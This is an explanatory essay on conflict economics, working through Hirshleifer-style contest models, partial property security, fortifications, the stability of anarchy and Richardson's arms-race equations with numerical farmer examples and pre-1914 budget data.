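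The better farmer does not fight back. One hour spent on arms would gain him only about 0.6 sacks and lose him 1.1, so he does better to keep farming and give up most of the grain. This is a kind of cooperation, since the valley is quiet and produces 335 of a possible 400 sacks, but one farmer lives off the other.

It also shows that the absence of fighting doesn't mean the two sides are equal. A side may be unarmed because nobody threatens it, or because resisting would use more resources than it would save.

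### When inputs are complements or agents dislike risk

These examples assume that an hour of work adds the same amount of output no matter how many hours the other side works. That is reasonable for two grain farmers, but less so if one neighbor catches fish, the other grows corn, and both want to eat some of each. Their work is then complementary, meaning more of one makes the other more valuable.

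Luke Heley's *The Paradox of Power* (2022) sets out the formula Hirshleifer used for this. If E1 and E2 are the resources each side puts into production, total output is proportional to

(E1^(1/c) + E2^(1/c))^c

At c = 1, the two inputs are added together, as before. Higher values of c make them more complementary, as might happen when two countries come to depend on each other through trade.

The strong form of the paradox of power fails when the neighbors' products complement each other. If the neighbors again have 140 and 60 hours, with m = 1 but c = 2, the richer one now spends 54 hours on arms and the poorer one 38, so the richer one wins 58 percent of the time instead of half. If he spent all his spare hours fishing, there would be plenty of fish but little corn, and another fish would add little, so he gives up little by moving some of that time to arms. The weak form still holds,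 since he has 70 percent of the resources but expects only 58 percent of the output.

The inverse link between productivity and power is more robust, but it depends on what "productive" means. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's version, which allows for complementary goods, if two sides have equal resources, the one whose good is less valuable at the margin ends up more powerful. But a better technique doesn't always make another hour of work more valuable. Suppose the value of the food is 2 × √(fish × corn), and the fisherman learns to catch four times as many fish per hour. Total value doubles, but another hour of fishing is still worth as much as another hour of farming, so the neighbors arm equally. If fish and corn were stronger complements, the better fisherman would gain power.

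*The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1997) uses a more general model, in which various improvements in an agent's productivity reduce its share of income, while larger initial resources increase it. Skaperdas therefore treats the link between productivity and income share as a strong tendency and warns against taking it literally.

Risk aversion can lead rivals to arm more when the winner takes everything. Suppose each farmer values grain by its square root, so that the hundredth sack means much less to him than the first. At m = 1, equal farmers then spend two thirds of their resources on arms instead of half. Each cares much more about getting some grain than about how much he gets, so he gives up output to improve his odds. If they divide the harvest without any risk, they go back to spending half, because each then wants as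 much grain as he can get.

Risk aversion alone cannot make the richer side more likely to win in this model, although Garfinkel and Skaperdas write that it would, like complementarity. If both farmers have the same attitude to risk and own nothing outside the pool, they face the same gamble over the same harvest, whoever brought more hours to it. They therefore have the same reasons to arm, and still arm equally as long as both have enough hours to do so. For resources to affect who is likely to win, the farmers would have to differ in some other way, such as how much they fear ending up with nothing.

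## What changes when only part of an agent's wealth can be seized?

If two equal farmers can seize each other's entire harvest, each spends a third of his hours on arms at m = 0.5 and half at m = 1. Those shares are the upper end of a range, because they are calculated as if none of the harvest were safe. Caruso (2012), in *Differentials in Property Rights in a Two-Sector Economy*, pointed out that most models of conflict make this assumption, although people in real conflicts have some income and wealth that their enemies cannot take. That property may be protected by a working court or lie on the far side of a mountain.

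Let k, the insecure share, be the fraction of output that others can contest. Each side keeps the rest of its own output without any arms. Side 1 then expects to receive

p1 × k × B + (1 − k) × (R1 − G1)

where B is total output, R1 is side 1's resources and G1 is its arms.

One more unit of arms raises side 1's chance of winning by about m × p1 × p2 / G1, but the pool it may win is now only k × B. The unit also costs side 1 one unit of its own output. It would have kept 1 − k of that unit for certain, and the other k with probability p1. Side 1 stops arming where the gain equals the cost:

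m × p1 × p2 × k × B / G1 = (1 − k) + k × p1

If both sides have resources R, then p1 and p2 are ½ and B is 2(R − G). Substituting these values gives mk(R − G) = (2 − k)G, so the defense burden is

G/R = km / (km + 2 − k)

At k = 1, this is m/(m + 1), the burden under full insecurity. At m = 1, it is simply k/2.

| Insecure share (k) | Burden at m = 0.5 | Burden at m = 1 | Burden at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
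| 0.05 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 5.3% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 25% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 67% |

At k = 0.2 and m = 1, each farmer spends ten hours on arms. They harvest 180 sacks, of which 36 are open to seizure, and each expects to end up with 90. A farmer now gives up 0.9 sacks of expected grain for each hour spent on arms, instead of 0.5, which discourages arming. But the harvest is 1.8 times as large as under full insecurity, which encourages it. At m = 1 these two effects cancel exactly, so the burden is proportional to k.

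The formula is only an illustration, but published models with partial security give the same answer at m = 1. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) uses the same payoffs, except that war may also destroy output. If war destroys nothing, the paper's condition for arming implies a burden of k/2 for equal rivals. If war destroys half of the contested output and nothing else, the burden at k = 0.5 falls from 25 to 17 percent, because there is less to win. Skaperdas and Vaidya treat total income as fixed and have each side pay for its own arms. With an income of 200 sacks, a fifth of it insecure, and no destruction, their formula also gives ten hours each.

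As k approaches zero, the model approaches the fight over the ownerless granary. Quitting becomes attractive again, because a farmer without arms still keeps the safe part of his harvest. Equal arming is an equilibrium only if m is at most (2 − k)/(1 − k). This limit is close to 2 when almost all of the harvest is safe, rises to 3 when half is safe, and no longer applies when none is safe.

Partial security also weakens the paradox of power. If the farmers have 140 and 60 hours, with m = 1 and k = 0.2, they still arm equally, at ten hours each. But the richer farmer now expects 122 sacks and the poorer one 58, whereas each expected 50 under full insecurity. The poorer farmer's arms can win him a larger share only of the output that can be seized.

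All of this takes k as given, but somebody had to pay for the court, and a farmer can also make his grain harder to take by building a wall around it.

### Walls and weapons

So far, the same arms have served for both attack and defense. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares*, separated offensive weapons, which people use to take property, from fortifications, which protect it. The security of property then depends on how much people choose to spend on each. Grossman and Kim focused on what they called a nonaggressive equilibrium, in which nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and all claims to property are fully secure.

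A simple example shows how such an equilibrium can arise. Each farmer has V = 60 sacks stored in a barn. Each hour he spends on walls or weapons costs him one sack of new grain, which nobody can seize. Both farmers build their walls first. Each then looks at his neighbor's wall and decides how many hours to spend on weapons. If the owner of a barn has spent H hours on his wall and the attacker has spent G hours on weapons, the owner keeps the share

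φH / (φH + (1 − φ)G)

of his grain, where φ is again his advantage of position.

An attacker's first hour of weapons wins him grain at a rate of V(1 − φ)/(φH) sacks, and later hours win less. If that rate is no more than one sack, attacking isn't worthwhile. The owner therefore deters every attack if

H ≥ V × (1 − φ)/φ

At φ = 0.75, he needs 20 hours of wall.

This works only if the attacker can see the wall before he decides whether to attack. If both farmers made all their choices at the same time, an owner who expected no attack would not build a wall, and attacking would then be worthwhile. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite earlier work that found the same problem in related models, where arms cannot keep the peace in any equilibrium without randomizing if rivals move simultaneously.

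The owner may also prefer to build a lower wall and accept some losses. An attacker facing a lower wall adds weapons until one more hour would win him just one sack. The owner then keeps a share of √(φH / ((1 − φ)V)). His best wall takes φV / (4(1 − φ)) hours, unless a smaller one would already deter every attack. Full deterrence is therefore his best choice whenever φ is at least two thirds. The table shows what each farmer spends.

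| Owner's advantage (φ) | Hours on walls | Hours on weapons | Total hours | Own grain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.67 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 33.8 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 50% |
| 0.33 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 18.8 | 25% |

Keeping the peace therefore takes little grain when walls work very well but a lot when they work only fairly well. At φ = 0.67, nobody attacks, but each farmer gives up 30 sacks of new grain to protect 60. He would give up the same amount at φ = 0.5, where each farmer loses half the grain in his barn and takes half of his neighbor's.

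At φ = 0.33, the farmers lose three quarters of their stored grain to each other, yet they put slightly less into walls and weapons than at φ = 0.75, where all of it is safe. Walls are now so ineffective that neither farmer builds much of one, and a low wall takes few weapons to overcome. Grossman and Kim also found a complex relation between economic welfare and the security of property. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) uses a formal model and historical cases to argue that a larger advantage for attackers can improve outcomes for states, contrary to the prevailing view that it always makes them worse.

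This result depends on the example's assumptions that raiders move grain from one barn to another without spoiling any, and that the barns are already full. If raids burned barns, or if farmers stopped storing grain they expected to lose, the losses from insecurity would be much larger than the hours in the table.

How much an owner spends on deterrence also depends on the attacker's strength. At φ = 0.75, a farmer whose neighbor can spare only three hours for weapons does best to spend about seven hours on a wall and lose about eight sacks. This leaves him with more than if he spent the 20 hours on the wall needed to deter the neighbor completely.

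Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Predation and Accumulation*, follow a similar choice through the generations of two families, one of which may prey on the other. While the predators are poor, their victims tolerate them. As the predators gain wealth relative to their victims, the victims' property becomes less secure and their productive capital grows more slowly. Eventually a generation of victims does better to build enough fortifications to stop the predation. Its property is secure, but it accumulates productive capital even more slowly than the generations that tolerated predation, because the fortifications take so many resources.

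If the farmers agreed to do without walls, each could rely only on his neighbor's promise not to attack. Grossman (2004), in *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes*, asked why even peaceful settlements rarely leave a border unfortified. His analysis starts from the premise that states can settle a dispute peacefully only if their promises not to attack are credible.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos show that unarmed peace is sometimes possible if war is destructive. Suppose two sides have equal resources, a share k of each side's output can be seized, and war destroys a tenth of all output, including the winner's. If one side arms slightly and attacks an unarmed rival, it takes everything open to seizure and ends up with 0.9 × (1 + k) times what it would have had in peace. It gains nothing from attacking if k is at most one ninth. If war destroys nothing, unarmed peace is impossible at any k above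 zero. Unarmed peace also fails when resources are too unequal, because the poorer side then has more to gain from war.

### Work that nobody can seize

People can also respond to insecurity by producing goods that others can't take. In one of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, they can make butter, which others may take, or margarine, which is inferior but safe. In Caruso's summary, the model has two kinds of equilibrium. Either both sides make butter and guns but no margarine, or both make only margarine. They are likely to choose margarine if it is productive enough relative to how decisive the conflict is.

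Property can be insecure even when the defense burden is low. In the valley at m = 1, each farmer expects 50 sacks if both grow grain and arm. Suppose an hour of work could instead produce 0.6 sacks of a root crop that raiders cannot dig up. Both farmers would be better off growing only roots, since each would have 60 sacks without needing weapons. Their defense burden would be zero, but because of insecurity their harvest would still be 40 percent below the 100 sacks they could have grown in safety.

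Caruso's model adds to farming and arming a safe activity with diminishing returns, which he calls ice cream, so people do some of all three. Suppose each farmer has a walled garden that yields 5 × √(hours) sacks. If a sheriff protected the fields, a farmer would spend about six hours in the garden, because any further hour would yield more in the fields. Without a sheriff, he expects to keep only half of each sack he grows in the fields, so he spends 25 hours in the garden. He divides the other 75 equally between grain and arms, and his defense burden is 37.5 percent instead of 50. If better tools raise the garden's yield to 6 × √(hours), he spends 36 hours there and 32 on arms.

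Caruso argues that governments can reduce conflict by supporting work that is hard to seize. He contrasts Indonesia, which promoted farming and manufacturing, with Nigeria, which concentrated on oil and has had a long conflict in the Niger Delta. The contrast fits the model, but it is weak evidence because the two countries differ in many other ways.

There is better evidence that arming depends on the value of what can be seized. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe another model, in which two groups contest some of a country's oil-producing land and sell the oil at the world price. Each group spends a quarter of the value of the contested land's oil on arms. If the price of oil doubles, so does this spending, even though the fraction of land that is insecure stays the same. Skaperdas and Vaidya also cite a study of Colombia by Dube and Vargas, who found that the 137 percent rise in oil prices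 from 1998 to 2005 increased paramilitary attacks by an additional 14 percent in the average oil-producing municipality.

When agents can trade, even safe property can give them a reason to arm. In *Insecure Property and the Efficiency of Exchange*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) consider two agents who each have secure land and labor and who dispute another piece of land. Both arm and then negotiate under the threat of a fight. They can either divide the disputed land without trading, or divide it and then trade with each other.

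If the two agents are identical, they arm more when they expect to trade. Without trade, their arms affect only how they divide the disputed land, but when they trade they bargain over everything they can produce together, so a stronger threat is worth more. Identical agents gain nothing from the trade itself, so the extra arms leave both worse off. Trade makes them better off only if they differ enough for its gains to outweigh the resources spent on the extra arms. Skaperdas and Syropoulos suggest that this helps explain why traditional economies with insecure property have often restricted exchange, and why countries have tended to remove such restrictions as property became more secure.

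## When is a balance among armed rivals stable, and when does one take over?

In the examples so far, the farmers began each season with the same hours, no matter who had won the last fight. If they fight over the land itself, a farmer who wins land this season can support more armed men next season and may use them to win still more.

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer studied rivals who divide their resources between working what they hold and fighting to keep or enlarge it. He concluded that a balance among them lasts only if the decisiveness of conflict is low enough and each rival's income exceeds the minimum it needs to survive.

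### Why a lead fades or grows

Suppose the valley has 200 acres, and each acre supports one hired hand, who can either grow one sack of grain a season or bear arms. Side 1 holds R1 acres and arms a fraction f1 of its hands, so f1 is its defense burden and f1 × R1 is its arms. Each season's fighting moves the boundary, and the ratio form determines how the two sides divide the land for the next season:

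new R1/R2 = (f1R1 / f2R2)^m

The boundary stops moving when the new ratio equals the old one. Collecting the land terms on one side then gives the steady state:

R1/R2 = (f1/f2)^(m/(1−m))

At m = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so a side that arms twice as large a fraction of its hands ends up with twice as much land. If both sides start with 100 acres, and the first arms 40 percent of its hands while the second arms 20 percent, the first holds 117 acres after one season and 125 after two, and its holdings approach 133. At m = 0.75, arming twice the fraction leads to eight times as much land, and at m = 0.9 to 512 times as much.

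The balance lasts only if m is below 1. Suppose both sides arm the same fraction of their workers, but one has four times the land and so four times the arms. At m = 0.5, its lead shrinks to the square root of four, or two to one, the next season and to about 1.4 to one the season after. The lead shrinks because an advantage in arms wins a smaller advantage in land.

At m = 1.5, each season raises the land ratio to the power 1.5 instead. A side that starts with 110 acres to its rival's 90 holds 164 after five seasons and 199 after eight, even though both arm the same fraction throughout. At m = 1, equal burdens preserve the initial division of land, but a side with a slightly higher burden gains land every season until it holds nearly all of it.

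When m is above 1, the steady-state formula gives a tipping point rather than a stable balance. At m = 1.5, a side that devotes twice as large a fraction of its resources to arms as its rival does takes over if it starts with more than an eighth of its rival's land, and loses everything if it starts with less.

This limit is stricter than the one in the fight over harvests. That fight had an equilibrium at every m, and the richer side's lead could grow only if m was above 3. Winning it brought more grain but no additional people for the next fight.

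### How much would each side arm?

Suppose each side chooses its burden to get the highest income in the steady state. If the valley has R acres in total, side 1's income is (1 − f1) × p1 × R, where p1 is its share of the land. The steady-state formula means that

p1 = f1^M / (f1^M + f2^M), with M = m/(1 − m)

This is the ratio form again, with the two burdens in place of arms and a new exponent, M. M is larger than m whenever m is between 0 and 1, so the conflict is more decisive over repeated seasons of fighting than in any single season. For example, an m of 0.75 gives an M of 3, and 0.9 gives 9.

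Side 1 raises its burden until the land it would gain is worth no more than the grain it would give up, which happens when

f1 = M × (1 − p1) × (1 − f1)

With N equal rivals, each holds 1/N of the land. Substituting this and the value of M gives

f = m(N − 1)/(N − m)

| Rivals (N) | Burden at m = 0.25 | Burden at m = 0.5 | Burden at m = 0.75 | Burden at m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 33% | 60% | 82% |
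| 3 | 18% | 40% | 67% | 86% |
| 10 | 23% | 47% | 73% | 89% |

As the number of rivals grows, the burden approaches m. With two rivals and m = 0.5, each side arms a third of its workers, the same share as in the fight over harvests. At m = 0.9, each side arms 82 percent, compared with 47 percent in that earlier model.

These burdens apply to patient rivals. If each side considered only the next season's income, two equal rivals would arm 20 percent of their workers at m = 0.5 and 31 percent at m = 0.9. Patient rivals arm more because they also expect to keep the land and use it to win more.

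The model also implies that rivals with the same aims and abilities end up the same size. Real states have stayed very unequal for centuries, so either differences in fighting skill, terrain or distance must also matter, or fighting must be too rare to even out their sizes.

### When incomes fall too low

A balance can be stable in the sense that leads fade and still leave everyone too poor to survive. In the equilibrium above, each rival's income is

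R(1 − m)/(N − m)

With 200 acres and m = 0.5, two rivals get 67 sacks each, three get 40, four get 29 and five get 22. If each needs 25 sacks to live, four can survive, but a fifth who fights his way in pushes everyone below the minimum. Without fighting, the same land could support eight.

Each new rival lowers the others' incomes, because the land is divided among more of them and each then arms a larger fraction of his hands. At m = 0.9, even two rivals would get only 18 sacks each, so they could not both survive, although m is below 1.

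New rivals might stay away if they could see that they would starve. But a valley filled to its limit has little margin for a poor harvest. With four rivals on 29 sacks, a harvest more than an eighth below normal would leave them all without enough to live on.

The minimum can also give a side a reason to arm more than would maximize its income. Suppose there are two farmers, m is 0.5 and each needs 60 sacks. If the first farmer raises his burden from 33 to 42 percent, his income falls from 67 sacks to 63, but his rival can get at most 59. The rival starves, and the first farmer can take all 200 acres.

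If both farmers try to starve each other out, both starve. If each needs only 40 sacks to survive, the plan fails, because the first farmer would go hungry before his rival did. So a balance is safest when everyone's income is well above the minimum they need.

### Formless disorder or a ruler

Hirshleifer opened his analysis with five examples of anarchy: states struggling over the world's resources, gangs at war in Chicago during Prohibition, miners against claim jumpers in the California gold rush, animals defending territories, and male elephant seals fighting over groups of females. In all five, rivals try to hold on to something durable. He argued that anarchy can break down into either "amorphy" or a more organized system such as hierarchy.

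In amorphy, which means the absence of form, nobody holds resources and everyone consumes them on the move. Biologists call this scramble competition and distinguish it from interference competition, in which animals keep others away from a resource. Hirshleifer's example is fish in the open sea, which do not try to defend territories because their food moves around so much.

In the valley, amorphy would mean that people stopped holding land and lived by foraging. If five landholders get 22 sacks each and a forager can gather the equivalent of 30, the landholders would do better by foraging. There may be little fighting in such a valley, but nobody has a reason to plant anything.

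Hierarchy is more likely when m is above 1, because one side then ends up with nearly all the land and can impose order on the rest. But this may only move the problem up a level, since a ruler who unites the valley still has to deal with the next one. Hirshleifer noted that groups from tribes to nation-states have some form of law inside them, while their relations with each other remain mainly anarchic.

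### Can rivals keep order without a ruler?

In *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order* (1997), a comment on Hirshleifer's paper, the economist Kevin Dowd accepted that violent anarchy tends to be fragile. But he argued that Hirshleifer had left out a third possibility, that it can give way to peaceful anarchy, in which people settle disputes without fighting or a state.

He argues that because conflict is costly, people have reason to agree on rules about who owns what, especially if they trade regularly. They can take disputes to an arbitrator. The loser complies because he would otherwise forfeit a posted bond, lose his trading partners or become an outlaw. Over time, the arbitrators' rules can grow into customary law. Hirshleifer had recognized that everyone could gain from a peaceful settlement, but he held that under anarchy no superior authority could enforce one.

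Dowd's main historical example is the Law Merchant, the commercial law that medieval European merchants developed and applied in their own courts. In one case, John of Homing sold herring that was supposed to match a three-barrel sample, but the lot contained sticklebacks and rotten fish. He made up the difference because the other merchants would otherwise have stopped dealing with him.

Dowd also cites the late nineteenth-century American West, where private agencies and vigilance committees enforced property rights. The historians he relies on considered it far more orderly than its reputation suggests. This is weaker evidence, because the West lay inside a country with an army and federal courts, even if they were often far away.

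Part of the disagreement is over what "anarchy" means. Dowd points out that Hirshleifer at one point defined it as a struggle without effective regulation by higher authorities or social pressures. On that definition, merchants who shun a cheat are not living in anarchy, because shunning is a social pressure. But the definition does not settle whether armed rivals can get from unregulated struggle to an order maintained by social pressure.

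The economist Peter Leeson made a similar case in the online journal Cato Unbound, using the examples of pirates' written constitutions, credit among African bandit traders in the nineteenth century, and life in Somalia after its state collapsed. A reply on the economics website Econlib (2007) argued that such agreements do not scale up. It cited Elinor Ostrom's case studies of shared resources, in which people governed themselves well only when the area had clear boundaries and membership was fixed. People must be able to see who breaks the rules and punish them, which is hard when millions of pirates can easily switch ships.

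Dowd's argument seems to apply only when a cheat depends on the others. His merchants could punish a cheat by refusing to trade, because he needed them more than they needed him. But a side that can take all the land in eight seasons may not need anyone's trade or goodwill.

People may also differ in what they want. *War or peace?* (2006) criticizes earlier theories for assuming that everyone in anarchy ranks peace, war and exploitation in the same order. Following Thomas Hobbes, it distinguishes moderates, who most want mutual cooperation, from dominators, who would rather exploit others. A dominator who expects to win has less to gain from arbitration, so peace may depend on who else is in the valley and how they respond to each other over time.

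### Do groups and neighborhoods change the result?

Hirshleifer's model treats each side as a single agent, but most real rivals are groups, whose members may leave the fighting to each other. Hausken (2006) added this problem in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* and found, contrary to Hirshleifer, that rivals could keep producing and fighting in a stable equilibrium even when m was above 1 and each member needed a high income. This is probably because a member bears the full burden of his own fighting but shares whatever land it wins, so a group does not fully exploit its advantage.

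In Hausken's model, the balance becomes gradually easier to upset as decisiveness rises, with no fixed limit at which it ends. So the limit at m = 1 is best read as a result about unified rivals. A group whose members work together without shirking would be closer to Hirshleifer's case than a loose alliance.

*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also lets winners carry their gains into later fights, but it simulates 10,000 agents instead of two. The agents sit on a grid and interact only with their four nearest neighbors. They can create wealth by cooperating, exploit cooperators, or fight. When an agent fights, it and its opponent each stake a fraction of their accumulated resources, and the ratio form gives each side's chance of winning the other's stake. Every agent loses a tenth of its resources each round and tends to copy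 neighbors who have more.

Cooperators and fighters could coexist once agents staked enough in each fight, but fighters became less common again when the stakes were even higher. Fighters also delayed the point at which exploiters took over.

When the reward for exploiting others was high enough, cooperation disappeared and left what the paper calls a dead economy. Since only cooperators create wealth, the remaining agents then fought over a pool that halved about every seven rounds. This breakdown differs from a takeover because production can end without anyone winning.

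The simulation is only loosely comparable with Hirshleifer's model because its agents imitate their neighbors instead of working out their best choice, and the fraction they stake is fixed in advance. Still, it suggests that a rivalry can last longer when each agent can reach only a few others.

### When only one side arms

All of these models use the ratio form. The difference form, which gives even an unarmed side some chance of winning, allows outcomes that the ratio form rules out. In 1989, Hirshleifer found two of these outcomes, peace and one-sided submission. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, completed the list by adding insurgency and war, and proved that each combination of stakes leads to exactly one equilibrium.

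Ewerhart's rivals compete for a fixed prize, like the farmers' granary, but they may value it differently. Let V1 and V2 be these values, and let each unit of arms cost 1. Under the earlier logistic formula, a side gains from arming against an unarmed rival only if it values the prize at more than 4/s, which is 100 at s = 0.04. The table applies Ewerhart's conditions to a few cases.

| V1 and V2 | Outcome | Side 1's arms | Side 2's arms |
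|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 80 | Peace | 0 | 0 |
| 200 and 80 | Submission | 44 | 0 |
| 700 and 150 | Submission | 81 | 0 |
| 500 and 150 | Insurgency | 79 | 0 (91% of the time) or 112 (9%) |
| 300 and 150 | War | Random | Random |

In peace nobody arms, and in submission only the stronger side does. With values of 200 and 80, side 1 spends 44 on arms and wins 85 percent of the time. Side 2 spends nothing, because arming would cost it more than it could expect to gain, and still has a 15 percent chance of winning.

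Submission is also possible when the weaker side values the prize at more than 100, but only if the stronger side values it far more. If V2 is 150, side 1 must value the prize at about 650 or more before it arms so heavily for its own reasons that side 2 gives up completely.

Below that level, side 2 sometimes strikes. In an insurgency, the stronger side keeps a constant force, while the weaker side is usually inactive but occasionally attacks with a larger force. With values of 500 and 150, the weaker side attacks 9 percent of the time, and 79 percent of those attacks succeed. The stronger side does not raise its permanent force to stop them, because they are too rare to justify it.

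If V1 falls to 300, the insurgency pattern would require attacks 35 percent of the time. Side 1 would then do better by raising its force to about 128, so the pattern breaks down and both sides vary their arms at random. Ewerhart calls this outcome war, or mutual raids. He also finds that an insurgency can turn into war because the stronger side starts to withdraw occasionally.

### How better weapons can end a peace

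Doubling the effect of everyone's weapons changes nothing in the ratio form, but in the difference form it affects the type of outcome just as doubling both sides' stakes would. Rivals who value the prize at 90 and 80 would behave like rivals who value it at 180 and 160. They would go from having no arms to war even though neither gained an advantage, so a balance of power does not guarantee peace in this model.

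If only one side's weapons improve, peace is more likely to turn into submission. Ewerhart suggests the Vikings' superior ships as an example. Cheaper arms for the weaker side can turn submission into insurgency and then war, as may have happened when the fur trade brought affordable firearms to Native Americans. A large enough advance on one side can also end a war by forcing the other to submit. More randomness in fighting can turn war into peace.

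Ewerhart concludes that advances in weapons cause conflict more often than they resolve it. His historical cases only illustrate the model, because he did not estimate anyone's stakes or the noise in any battle.

The four outcomes also depend on the kind of randomness in the contest. Ewerhart's main results cover smooth, bell-shaped distributions such as the logistic and the normal. If all random shocks within some range are equally likely, three of the outcomes remain, but insurgency almost never occurs because it requires the weaker side's stake to exactly equal the threshold for arming.

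Rivals do not need to be very sophisticated to end up near the equilibrium, at least in the bell-shaped case. Ewerhart shows that if each side repeatedly chooses its best reply to the other's past behavior, the frequencies of their choices approach the equilibrium.

One can also use the difference form in the fight over 200 acres, where winning land helps a side fight later. With s = 0.04 and equal burdens, a small lead in land fades only if each side arms less than a quarter of its workers. If both arm 20 percent, they gradually return to 100 acres each. If both arm a third, a small lead grows until one side has about 177 acres, but the other keeps the remaining 23.

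So under the difference form, the same weapons can support a stable balance or lead to domination, depending on how heavily the rivals arm. An agreement to arm less could stabilize the balance as well as save resources. Under the ratio form, an equal cut in both burdens would leave the limit at m = 1.

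## When does an arms race settle, and when does it escalate?

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began writing equations for the causes of war during the First World War. His model of an arms race is older than the contest models and leaves out most of what they contain. Its nations simply react to each other, whereas the farmers in the earlier examples weighed what they would gain from arms against what they would give up.

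Let x and y be the two nations' arms. Richardson supposed that they change over time at the rates

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first nation arms faster when its rival has more arms, and k measures how strongly it reacts. (This k is unrelated to the insecure share.) The term −ax reflects the cost of arms, which slows the nation's buildup as its stock grows. The constant g is a standing grievance that would make the nation arm even against an unarmed rival. The constants l, b and h play the same roles for the second nation.

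Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, so that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Substituting y = (lx + h)/b into the first equation gives the rest point:

x* = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y* = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

Whether the nations ever get there depends on how their reactions echo. Suppose the first nation adds one unit of arms for some outside reason. The second eventually adds l/b units in reply, and the first answers with k/a times that amount. One unit therefore comes back as kl/ab units. If this is less than one, each echo is weaker than the last and the race settles. The condition for stability is

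ab > kl

The table follows two identical nations that start unarmed, with a = b = g = h = 1.

| Years | Arms at k = l = 0.5 | Arms at k = l = 0.9 | Arms at k = l = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 536 |
| In the end | 2 | 10 | No limit |

At 1.1, the formula for the rest point gives −10, but the nations never approach that level. The last two columns are similar for the first two years, although one race eventually settles at 10 and the other never settles.

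Because the condition depends on the product kl, a weak reaction by one nation can offset a strong reaction by the other. If k = 2 and l = 0.4, the first nation reacts very strongly, but the race still settles, at arms levels of 15 and 7.

In this kind of race, when the two nations have the same coefficients and grievances, any gap between their arms closes over time, even when both totals grow without limit. In the fights over land, by contrast, the winner could use the land it took to extend its lead.

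Richardson also considered nations that react to the gap between their rival's arms and their own, so that k multiplies y − x instead of y. This race always settles, so he rejected it as a full account, since arms races do happen. But a nation may want more than parity. Britain's policy before the First World War, for example, was to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. If each nation wants 10 percent more arms than the other has, and closes the gap to that target at a rate of 1 per year, the race escalates unless the drag of cost is above 0.1 per year.

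### Nations without a quarrel

The grievances g and h move the rest point but do not appear in the stability condition. Two unarmed nations stay unarmed if both grievances are zero. If both are positive, disarmament cannot last, because arms start to rise again from zero at the rates g and h.

A negative grievance means a nation is content. With k = l = 0.5 and g = h = −1, the rest point is −2 for each nation, so both disarm completely. Richardson let x stand for threats minus cooperation, which he measured by trade, so a negative x means that cooperation exceeds threats.

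A contented nation may still arm in response to a rival's arms. With k = l = 0.9, a nation with a grievance of 1 settles at 2.9 units of arms, and a contented rival with a grievance of −0.5 settles at 2.1.

Even two contented nations can race if they react strongly to each other's arms. With k = l = 1.1 and g = h = −1, the formula again gives a rest point, at 10 each, but it is now a tipping point. Both nations keep arming if their arms total more than 20 and disarm if they total less, so a single agreed cut from 12 each to 8 each would end the race for good. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness, which in his notation means a high k or l, not a high g or h.

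### When nations react late

Governments take time to notice what a rival has built and longer to answer it. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied nations that respond to the arms levels of some time ago. They proved that ab > kl is then no longer sufficient. The delay must also be shorter than

π / (4(ab − kl)) × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))]

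For identical nations with a = b = 1, this limit simplifies to π / (2(1 + k)), which is 1.05 years at k = 0.5 and 0.83 years at k = 0.9. With a longer delay, the nations overshoot alternately and by more each time, so one has too many arms while the other has too few. An earlier paper by Hill put the limit three times too high.

This result holds only if nations react late to their own costs as well as to their rival's arms. If they react late only to their rival's arms, a race with ab > kl still settles, but more slowly.

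### The budgets of 1909 to 1913

Richardson tested his equations on the race before the First World War, with France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. He assumed that both alliances had the same reaction coefficient k and the same drag a. Adding the two equations then gives

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

so the yearly increase in total spending should rise in a straight line with the total. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce his budgets for each country. The table combines them by alliance, in millions of pounds.

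| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
| Total | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |
| Total above 194 | 5.2 | 10.8 | 20.9 | 44.7 | 95.0 |

The four yearly increases lie very close to a line with a slope of 0.73 per year, so k exceeds a and the race is unstable. Richardson calculated that the line reaches zero growth at a total of £194 million, which he took to be the amount of defense spending that goodwill between the alliances could have offset. The alliances spent £199 million in 1909, and he thought the £5 million excess started the race. The last row of the table shows this excess roughly doubling every year, as a slope of 0.73 implies.

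Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes his comment that foreign politics then lay "between the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man."

The fit is striking, but the line has two free parameters and is fitted to only four points. The same assumptions also imply that, if both alliances have the same coefficients, the gap between their budgets should move toward a fixed level in ever smaller steps. But the gap widened by £2.6 million, then £6.7 million, then £10.6 million, and then shrank by £6.9 million. Germany's budget hardly changed from 1909 to 1911 and then rose by half in two years, which looks more like a decision than a steady reaction.

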